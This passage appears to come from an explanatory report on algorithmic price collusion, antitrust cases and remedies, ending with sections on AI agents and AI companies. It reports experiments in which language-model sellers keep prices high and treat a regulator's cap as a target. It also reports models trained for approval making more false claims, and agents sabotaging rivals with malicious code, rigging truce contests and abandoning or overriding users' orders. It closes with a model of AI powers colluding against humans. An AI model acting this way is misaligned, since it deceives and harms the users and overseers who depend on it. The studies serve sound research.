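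To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose among buildings. They then calculated what each building's costs would have to be if its management company maximized only its own profit, and if all users of the same software maximized their joint profit. Under the correct assumption, the unexplained part of those costs should be unrelated to certain market conditions that affect markups but not costs. The joint-profit assumption fit better for both products before the merger. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products, and the results after the merger were inconclusive.

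The difference between the two assumptions is $25 a month per apartment in 2019. For the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, that is about $1.3 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim report $1.5 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. The housing group NLIHC reports the Council's much higher estimate as $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023.

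In an article on the PYMNTS website, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offer one explanation for the lower estimate. Apartment buildings are usually almost full, so when one raises its rent, its rivals have little room for tenants who want to leave. The building loses few tenants to rivals even without coordination, so it has less to gain from coordinating.

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and do not claim to have detected an act of coordination. Pooling landlords' data can also change rents even if each landlord still maximizes its own profit. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues have begun to separate this information effect from collusion.

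### Batteries that hold back for their rivals

Large batteries store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, usually in the evening. In Australia, their owners submit bids for every five-minute interval, and most use software to do this. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, control two thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) tests whether batteries with different owners but the same software compete with each other.

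The data are unusually good because they contain the bids, and the rules that turn bids into prices are public. Eschenbaum looked for batteries that had priced some of their electricity too high to sell, then recalculated the market with those bids lowered. An owner may hold electricity back because it could be worth more later, so the test also estimates the value of keeping it. If selling would still have been more profitable, the owner gave up profit by holding back. The question is then whether holding back helped other batteries with the same software.

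Eschenbaum measures this with λ, the weight a battery's bids place on the profits of other owners' batteries with the same software. It is 0 if only the owner's profit counts and 1 if the other batteries' profits count equally. In the evening peak, the estimate was close to 1 when one vendor controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity with bids near the market price. Below 30%, there was no sign of the effect. Above 70%, a single owner usually held most of the capacity, so the test no longer worked.

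As a check, Eschenbaum put together 500 comparable groups of batteries that used different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real group did. The effect also appeared mainly in bids submitted within 15 minutes of the sale, when the price was easy to predict, so it does not depend on information available only later.

A single battery's decision to hold back typically raised the regional price by $1.28 per megawatt-hour. The total cost to consumers was about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national electricity market but could grow with the number of batteries. The estimate holds all other bids fixed, so it does not show what prices would be if every battery competed.

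In July 2025 a reform required the market to publish how much energy each region's batteries held. Batteries then responded better to shortages, but bids from batteries using the same software also moved together more closely. As in Perth and Germany, the sellers' software also had access to information published to make the market work better.

### Which explanation fits where

Evidence for coordination among clients of the same software vendor is now stronger than evidence for learned tacit collusion. It comes from studies of two very different markets, neither of which found the same effect among sellers using different software. But neither study could examine the programs. A vendor may have designed its software to take clients' joint profit into account, or identical programs may have learned not to compete with each other, in which case the coordination would also be learned tacit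 collusion.

The German stations provide the best field evidence for learned tacit collusion. Records of which vendor each station used could greatly strengthen or weaken that evidence, and Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to collect them. No field study has repeated Calvano and colleagues' test of forcing one program to cut its price, so the evidence that pricing programs learn on their own to punish price cuts still comes only from simulations.

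Software that responds better to demand has sometimes lowered prices, as it did for renters during the recession. An average effect on prices or profits can therefore hide gains for some customers and losses for others. *The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, 2026) examines what AI pricing means for firms' performance, but any of the three mechanisms could improve it.

The CMA counts only "a few" real-world studies and sees no consensus yet. The German data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019, before firms could use language models to set prices. No one yet knows whether language-model agents keep prices high for paying customers, as they do in artificial markets.

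## Attempts to restore competition

A court can treat a software vendor that coordinates its clients' prices as the organizer of a cartel. But antitrust law barely covers cases where separate programs have each learned that undercutting is unprofitable, because nobody has made an agreement.

### Why parallel pricing is legal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies and also "concerted practices," meaning knowing coordination that falls short of an agreement. Under either law, whoever brings a case must show that the companies reached an understanding, so two gas stations that keep their prices at $2 because each expects the other to match a cut have not broken the law.

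One reason for leaving the owners alone is that a court could hardly tell them what to do instead. It would have to order each owner to set its price as if the other would never react, and then work out every day what that price should have been.

Because cartels hide, American plaintiffs may use circumstantial evidence to prove an agreement, but matching prices alone are not enough. The Third Circuit's federal appeals ruling on New Jersey hotels, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), lists three kinds of additional evidence, called plus factors: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a competing firm, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two often prove little in a market with few sellers, because such sellers always have a motive to keep prices up, and one that expects retaliation has a good reason of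 its own not to cut them. This makes illegal conduct harder to prove in markets where tacit collusion is easier.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, holding that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else could plausibly explain them. But companies can coordinate through software without speaking to each other. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies shared an online booking system. Its operator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts, then changed the software so that larger discounts took extra steps. The court ruled that judges could presume an agency that knew of the message had joined a concerted practice, unless it had objected publicly, reported the matter or otherwise distanced itself.

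### Two groups of casino hotels

Two American appeals courts have ruled in cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. Its main program, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day, and Cendyn has advertised that clients accept 90% of the recommendations.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate software licenses together raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through the software |
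| Rivals' private data | Guests did not allege that Cendyn shared it | Guests alleged that Cendyn pooled it |
| Period in which hotels adopted the software | About 2004–2014 | 2004–2018 |
| Result | Dismissed | Case continues |

The Las Vegas guests had also alleged an agreement among the hotels, but a lower court found too little to support it and they dropped the claim on appeal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit therefore considered only the hotels' licenses for Cendyn's software. Under a license, the hotel must pay and Cendyn must supply the software, but the hotel remains free to charge less than its neighbors. The judges compared Cendyn to a firm that sells the same market research to several hotels. The hotels might all learn that gamblers like to sleep late and start charging for late checkout, but they would still compete for guests.

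The comparison works if the software only helps each hotel understand demand. It works less well if the software has learned that price cuts lead to more price cuts, because a hotel that follows its advice then has less reason to compete. Still, the court held that parallel conduct is lawful when each firm decides for itself, even if it knows what its rivals are doing. In footnotes, the judges said their analysis might change if a vendor shared clients' confidential data, and they did not decide whether a hotel may give a vendor binding control over its prices.

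The American Antitrust Institute, which filed a brief supporting the guests, objected that the judges had looked for a restraint in the licenses instead of asking whether the licenses had raised prices. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025), and the Supreme Court refused to take it in April 2026.

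The Atlantic City guests alleged that the software combined each hotel's current prices and occupancy with the same private data from its competitors. Cendyn allegedly told hotels to override a recommendation only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did so. One of its former vice presidents encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom." Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%.

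On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that these allegations were enough for the case to continue. It gave particular weight to the casinos, because a casino hotel with an empty room loses the guest's gambling revenue as well as the room rate. Falling occupancy should therefore have led at least some hotels to cut prices, and the judges could think of no explanation for the high prices except collusion. But that collusion could have been tacit. Although gambling revenue makes undercutting more tempting, hotels could still keep prices high without an agreement if they put more weight on future profits.

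The alleged data pooling is therefore stronger evidence than the prices. A competing hotel has little reason to let its rivals benefit from its current private data unless it expects something in return. The court also rejected the comparison with gas stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas, because a spreadsheet does not collect private data from one station to advise another.

The Third and Ninth Circuits were answering different questions, and the Ninth Circuit had said that data sharing might matter, although the law firm A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* describes the two courts as reaching opposite conclusions. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, calls the Atlantic City ruling the first by an appeals court to directly address what plaintiffs must allege when they accuse competitors of conspiring through a shared algorithm.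 Neither court decided how Cendyn's software works, and the Atlantic City guests still have to prove their claims. The rulings would not help customers of hotels whose separate programs only read each other's public prices.

### The RealPage settlements

The U.S. Justice Department's case against RealPage, a rental software company, also concerned private data. The department alleged that RealPage's software used landlords' confidential information to set rents and had features that limited rent cuts. A settlement proposed in November 2025 bars RealPage from using competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent. The company may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop surveying landlords for sensitive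 information, and keep pricing strategies out of its meetings with them.

Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing under the settlement. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the terms would last seven years, or four if the Justice Department decides it no longer needs to oversee the company. A court-appointed monitor would check on RealPage for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025), so the rules could outlast the monitoring by several years.

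A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the settlement a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing." The settlement needs a judge's approval, and the government was still defending it in court in May 2026 (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Several states are pursuing their own claims and reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal has made those claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

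Some evidence supports the critic's objection. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among landlords who used the same software, but could not tell whether private data caused it. A program could take rivals' profits into account using public rents, and Perth's gas stations coordinated using only posted prices. The rule against features that limit rent cuts may therefore help renters as much as the rules about data.

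Renters who sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators obtained a settlement fund of $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has approved the settlement. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments comes to $105 million a month, so the fund would repay between three and four months out of about 85. The estimate is for 2019 and may not hold for the whole period, and settlements are smaller when plaintiffs might lose at trial. But landlords who expected to give back only about 4% of what they gained from coordinating would still find it profitable.

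### State laws on shared algorithms

Some states have tried to restore competition by regulating pricing software directly. California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data. It bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy and coercing another firm into adopting the method's recommended prices. The law also makes cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. They still have to allege a conspiracy, unless they can show coercion.

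In the same month, New York passed a law that applies only to rental housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyzes data from several landlords. Another New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This second law concerns personalized prices, which a seller can charge without coordinating with rivals, though news reports sometimes describe both as laws on algorithmic pricing.

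The California law and the New York rental law both focus on shared software. If two gas stations used different pricing programs, and each program learned from the other station's posted prices that price cuts are unprofitable, laws of this kind would not help their customers.

### Rewarding the first to confess

When rivals have made an agreement, authorities can offer leniency to the first one that reports it. Suppose the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering a cartel on their own and would fine each member $1 million. A member that secretly undercuts the others still faces an expected fine of $100,000. With full leniency, it can undercut them, confess and pay no fine. Any other member could do the same first, so a member that doubts its partners has a reason to confess before they do.

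*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examines twenty years of American cartel cases around 1993, when the Justice Department made its leniency program more generous. Discoveries rose at first and later fell below their earlier level. This would be expected if the program first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, but the later fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had become better at hiding. Companies can also use leniency selectively, as Rhône-Poulenc did when it reported a weak cartel and kept quiet about a stronger one.

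Leniency for firms that confess does nothing about tacit collusion, because tacit collusion isn't a crime. In the Exeter experiment, preventing groups of four sellers from talking would have eliminated almost all of the overcharge, but pairs kept prices well above the competitive level even without talking. Groups that had talked also kept their prices high afterward, so breaking up a cartel may leave much of the overcharge in place.

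### Showing buyers the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can act without proving anything about its sellers' intentions. It can show customers only the seller with the lowest price, which gives every seller a stronger reason to undercut. In the logit market with two sellers, this rule would change prices and consumer surplus as follows, if the platform picks at random between sellers with the same price:

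| | Customers see both sellers | Customers see only the cheaper seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price if sellers compete | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Consumer surplus if sellers compete | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Price if sellers collude fully | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| Consumer surplus if sellers collude fully | 0.33 | 0.29 |

If the sellers compete, the rule pushes the price down to cost and customers gain. It also raises the discount factor required for full collusion from about 0.39 to 0.50. But sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 can still collude. If they do, customers are slightly worse off than before because, although they pay less, some would have preferred the product that the platform hides.

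Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules of this kind in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. They found that a platform can use such rules to help customers and itself, but the rules may need to take account of past behavior and treat sellers unequally. For example, a seller that cuts its price can keep its prominent place for a while even if a rival then goes slightly lower. This weakens the punishment that makes collusion possible. In the extreme case, where an undercutter keeps all the customers for good, the two sellers cannot sustain collusion, however patient they are.

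The disadvantage is that such a rule protects a seller from a cheaper rival, which is normally bad for customers. It also works only if the platform wants lower prices. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may gain from extra sales at low prices, but it may also gain from high prices, so its interests may not match the customers'.

### Auditing a seller's regret

A regulator could also check whether each seller could have earned more, regardless of how it set its prices. Hartline and colleagues developed such an audit in 2024 and 2025, based on the no-regret standard for learning programs. The auditor uses a seller's data to estimate how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one, given what its rivals charged at the time. If the seller was competing, this amount should be small.

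An auditor can check whether each of two gas stations could have earned more by charging a different price. If both charge $2, each could have earned $240 a day more at $1.99, so both fail the audit. If both charge $1.50, neither could have earned more at another price, so both pass. The auditor doesn't need to find messages between the stations, read their software or force a price cut. The audit uses a stricter standard, swap regret, because a rival can manipulate some pricing programs that meet only the ordinary regret standard and profit at their expense.

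The audit would also flag high prices that involve no collusion in the legal sense. In the earlier example, one seller's software always charged 0.10 less than its slower rival. The faster seller could have earned about 3% more by changing its price if the slower seller's price had stayed fixed, and the slower seller could have earned about 7% more if the faster seller's price had stayed fixed. An auditor with a low enough tolerance would fail both, although each was responding sensibly to the other's behavior.

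But a seller can pass by exaggerating its costs, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge. If the gas stations claim that fuel costs them $1.98 a gallon, a price of $2 appears to earn each of them $10 a day. Cutting to $1.99 would double a station's sales but halve its apparent margin, so the station would still appear to earn $10, and the regret disappears. An auditor can check this claim against wholesale fuel prices, but would find it much harder to check the cost of an extra night in a hotel room.

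The audit also needs information about prices the seller did not charge. A station that has charged $2 every day has no record of how many drivers would have come at $1.99. The first version of the audit required sellers to try every price now and then. The later version relaxes this requirement and assumes the worst outcome consistent with the data. Under both versions, a seller has to experiment enough to show that it is competing.

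A failed audit does not prove collusion, because software that has learned badly can also cause regret, as in many of den Boer and colleagues' simulated markets. Customers might still benefit if the audit led a firm to replace such software. The audit can also miss harm if it covers only one seller. The station whose rival drew its price by lottery would pass, although its customers paid far more than the competitive price.

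### Supervising language-model sellers

Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested what happens when a regulator supervises language-model sellers as they set prices. In their repeated two-seller market, the regulator either recorded prices without intervening, asked a seller to revise its price once, or vetoed the price. They tried each method on three models and found that the best method for one model could work poorly for another.

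The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive benchmark. For DeepSeek-Chat V3, asking for a revision worked better and pushed prices below the benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three methods, and in its notes it treated the regulator's cap as a limit to stay just below. A cap can therefore give a seller a price to aim for. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the cap near the competitive price, which an experimenter can calculate but a regulator of a real market usually has to estimate. The regulator also could not rely on the agents' private notes or public explanations, because neither reliably revealed their strategies.

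An experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), which Lee describes, suggests that telling agents not to collude does not remove the need for fines or vetoes. Pairs of agents, powered by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in every combination, chose how much of two goods to produce. The researchers ran 90 markets without rules, 90 in which the instructions prohibited collusion, and 90 with an external enforcement mechanism. The mechanism reduced collusion, but the written prohibition did not.

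This fits with GPT-4's behavior in Fish and colleagues' work, where the model called collusion illegal when asked about it but kept prices high as a seller. An agent may also not recognize its behavior as collusion. If it has only noticed that price cuts tend to go badly, a rule against agreeing with competitors doesn't obviously apply. Different wording might work better, and a prohibition that fails with three models may work with another, but a regulator would have to test each model to find out.

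### An enforcer who can see and compel

These remedies require an outsider who can observe the rivals and force them to act against their wishes. The experimenters could do both, because every price passed through their software and no agent could refuse a veto. A large marketplace can do nearly the same, since it sees every listing and can hide any seller. A court has the power but often lacks the information, so it benefits from offering leniency to rivals who confess. Leniency works only because the court can punish those who do not confess.

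Publishing information without power over sellers can weaken competition further. Fuelwatch could not tell Perth's gas stations what to charge, and the prices it published helped BP teach its rivals a pricing pattern. A regret audit would be similarly weak if the auditor could not demand accurate cost data or penalize sellers that failed the audit.

An enforcer with both abilities must also want competition. The Southern legislatures and courts behind the anti-enticement laws had both abilities but used them to protect planters from competition. Sharecroppers without a vote could not replace those legislators and judges.

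## How AI systems and AI companies treat people they compete over

Rivals can compete through advertising, promises and attentive service as well as low prices. Drivers can read a gas price before they stop, but shoppers often can't tell whether an advertisement is true until they have paid, and voters may never find out whether a campaign message was accurate. When people can't check claims before they choose, the rival that sounds best can win even if it serves them worse.

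### Training models to win approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen and one of Meta's Llama, to please an audience and measured whether they became less honest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task came with a real product description, candidate biography or news article.

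For each one, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. The model then trained on the message that most of them picked. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person would think.

El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models compete on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o checked every message for false product claims in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made the model no more persuasive.

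| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The study's abstract gives somewhat different pairs of figures for sales and elections because it combines the gain from one training run with the harm from another.

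In five of the six rows, the model won more often and misled people more often, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist, with attacks on the "radical progressive left," though some voters may want such messages.

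The trained Llama model's sales pitches were also more persuasive to real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches, and the participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The increases are large in relative terms but mostly small in absolute ones. Llama's false sales claims rose by 14%, or about three more per thousand pitches, while Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning did not always require deception. Qwen made 40% more false sales claims but gained almost no sales, so the training itself may have made the model less careful, whether or not false claims attracted buyers. Training a model on randomly picked messages would help separate this effect from the effect of favoring messages that attract buyers.

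The simulated buyers also had no protection beyond their own judgment. In a real market, a rival could point out that the case isn't silicone, and a disappointed customer could leave a bad review, but both would come too late to help the first buyers.

None of this required collusion. In New York's emissions tests, competition gave drivers what they wanted and harmed the people who breathed the exhaust. Here, the seller misleads the customer it is trying to win, and adding another seller under the same pressure would not obviously help.

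### Truces between agents

Once people have chosen an AI agent, it may have to deal with agents that serve others. Anthropic, whose agents had formed a cartel in a pricing game, also tested what agents do when their orders conflict. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed.

With every model Anthropic tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

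The more capable models were not always gentler. Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, and in some runs they won by force and then gave back what they had taken.

Whether a truce served the users depended on its terms. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. This returned the decision to people who could find out which language the software should use.

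In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest over whose version ran best. In one run, the agent using the language Rust looked for criteria that would appear neutral but probably favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping." The losing agents then handed over the software and abandoned their users' orders.

Unlike colluding gas stations, which keep the extra money drivers pay, the agents gained nothing for themselves from these truces. At least two of the three users were going to be disappointed anyway, and a truce left the users with working software, which an endless fight might not have. The contests were still a problem because the agents decided whose order to abandon, under rules they had negotiated among themselves. Users who saw only the peaceful result might not learn that their own agent had conceded.

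### One agent each, or one for everyone?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether people do better with an agent of their own when they have to share something scarce. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to add their changes to the same software, patients who needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups ordering food or booking travel together. In each scenario, it compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages.

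The table gives results for two of the five models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The third row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to make way got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
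|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, one member of each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of the damage came from neglect. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% as teams in the computing setting grew from four agents to sixteen. In the joint orders, the request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached that agent's working context by checkout in only 47–67% of cases.

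Some agents also acted against other agents' users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Those runs usually produced more total value, although some users had reason to complain. In the joint orders, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65–77% of runs, depending on the model. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models, according to Opus 5, which judged its own runs as well as Sonnet 5's.

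Better rules removed much of the problem. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. They also reran joint orders that had failed. When they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

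A loyal agent therefore protects users differently from rivals who compete for their business. These users could not switch to a better agent, so no agent had to win them over. The single agent did well in a setting where it had no self-interested goals. If it had been trying to profit from its users, they would have been dealing with a monopolist.

### Signs of rivalry among AI companies

The companies that make these models compete for paying users. The cost of getting a given level of performance from an AI model has also fallen steeply.

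Prices can fall because of cheaper technology as well as competition, and even a monopolist passes on some of its savings. How much it passes on depends on how its customers respond to lower prices. In the earlier logit market with four sellers, if the unit cost fell from 1 to 0.50, competing sellers would lower their price from 1.33 to 0.83, while a monopolist would lower its price only from 2.05 to 1.95. A steep fall in price would therefore be good evidence of competition in that market. But if lower prices make many new uses worthwhile, as they may with AI, a monopolist would also have reason to cut prices sharply.

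Senior employees of several leading AI companies gave more direct evidence in a statement they signed in July 2026, which Huamani (2026) describes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, meaning that a company that slows down alone expects to lose ground to the others. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

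### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing their progress for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

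The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, leaving subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs ask for three times their damages and an order that the companies stop. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

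This case relies almost entirely on what the companies announced, whereas cartel cases usually depend on evidence of secret meetings. The plaintiffs write that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." Stan (2026) explains how they use the sequence of statements in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

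The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them for comment the day after the filing. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026, so the allegations remain untested.

If the plaintiffs are right, this is explicit collusion and goes beyond Harrington's gray area, because the rivals replied to the public proposal. It is less clear what they agreed to. A company can welcome a proposal to slow down without committing to delay any particular model, and working together on safety could mean sharing test results without changing release dates. The plaintiffs' case will be harder to win if they cannot identify an improvement that subscribers would otherwise have received.

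A secret or purely verbal pact would also be hard to keep. The companies can see each other's released products but little of the research behind them, so a member could quietly work ahead, much as Stigler's steel mill could offer secret discounts. A pact among four companies also does not bind other developers.

### Harm to customers or protection for bystanders?

If an AI system escaped human control, the AI companies' subscribers would suffer, and so would many people who don't subscribe. A slowdown could deprive subscribers of better products and still leave them safer, as OPEC's limits on oil production raised prices for drivers but reduced emissions. But the companies could also use a slowdown to stop competing over safety, as German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

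Competition might be weak protection here for the same reason as in El and Zou's experiment. Subscribers can tell whether a new model writes better code, but they can hardly judge how likely it is to evade control. When a company delays a model to test it, customers notice the delay, but most of them can't see any gain in safety. This fits the employees' complaint about pressure not to slow down alone.

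The plaintiffs disagree that the companies should solve this problem among themselves. They argue that a competitive market allows both responsibility and progress. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also takes the danger seriously, warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Such companies might choose the safety measures that cost them least, or that new competitors would find hardest to afford.

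The EU's top antitrust official has also presented competition as a safeguard, while raising concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official was more cautious that day, September 17, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

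Washington's attitude then hardened. The AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, which goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's response in October. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect their position from newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

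The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the authorities. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted regulation instead, thinking that AI developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

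Protecting bystanders may not count as a defense in court. American judges usually assess cooperation between rivals by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. One of the Chamber's experts doubts that they can consider other benefits, and cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. A judge who followed that decision strictly could find a slowdown illegal even if it made everyone safer.

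Several of the experts suggested that the companies use an existing procedure, the business review letter. Companies describe a joint project to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the project. Such a letter could allow AI companies to warn each other about dangerous behavior they have found in testing, while each still decides for itself when to release a model.

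## The arguments over whether AI powers would compete for human favor

Subscribers can sue Anthropic or OpenAI over a slowdown, or switch to another company. People may have neither option with an AI power, which by definition can bargain with human institutions or coerce them. Nobody has seen several such powers deal with people, so the arguments over whether they would compete for human favor rest on theory and historical comparison.

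### Two powers bidding for human cooperation

Suppose that human cooperation, including labor, electricity, computers and legal permission, is worth 100 a period to whichever of two AI powers wins it. Humans accept no less than 10, because they could produce that much without either power. Each period, both powers offer humans a share of the 100, and humans work with the higher bidder. If the offers are equal, humans divide their work between the two powers.

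If the powers compete, they outbid each other until humans get almost all of the 100, just as drivers got gas at cost. If both offer only 10, each keeps 45. A power that offered 11 would keep 89 in that period, but its rival would then start bidding too, and neither would keep much afterward. By the formula for two sellers, each power does better by holding back if δ, the weight it puts on the next period, is at least 0.5.

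The minimum of 10 matters only if the powers collude. If the AI powers bought up land and power plants until humans could produce just 2 on their own, competing powers would still pay humans nearly 100, but colluding powers would pay them 2.

Human cooperation may also lose its value as AI systems improve. If it is worth only 20, competition gives humans almost 20 and collusion still gives them 10. The threshold for collusion stays at 0.5 because the size of the prize cancels out. Once the value falls below 10, neither power makes an acceptable offer, and humans live on what they produce themselves, if the powers leave them alone. A very fast decline would undermine collusion because the powers would have little future profit to protect. If the value halved every period, no δ would be high enough to sustain collusion, but the powers would then be competing for something that would soon be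 worthless.

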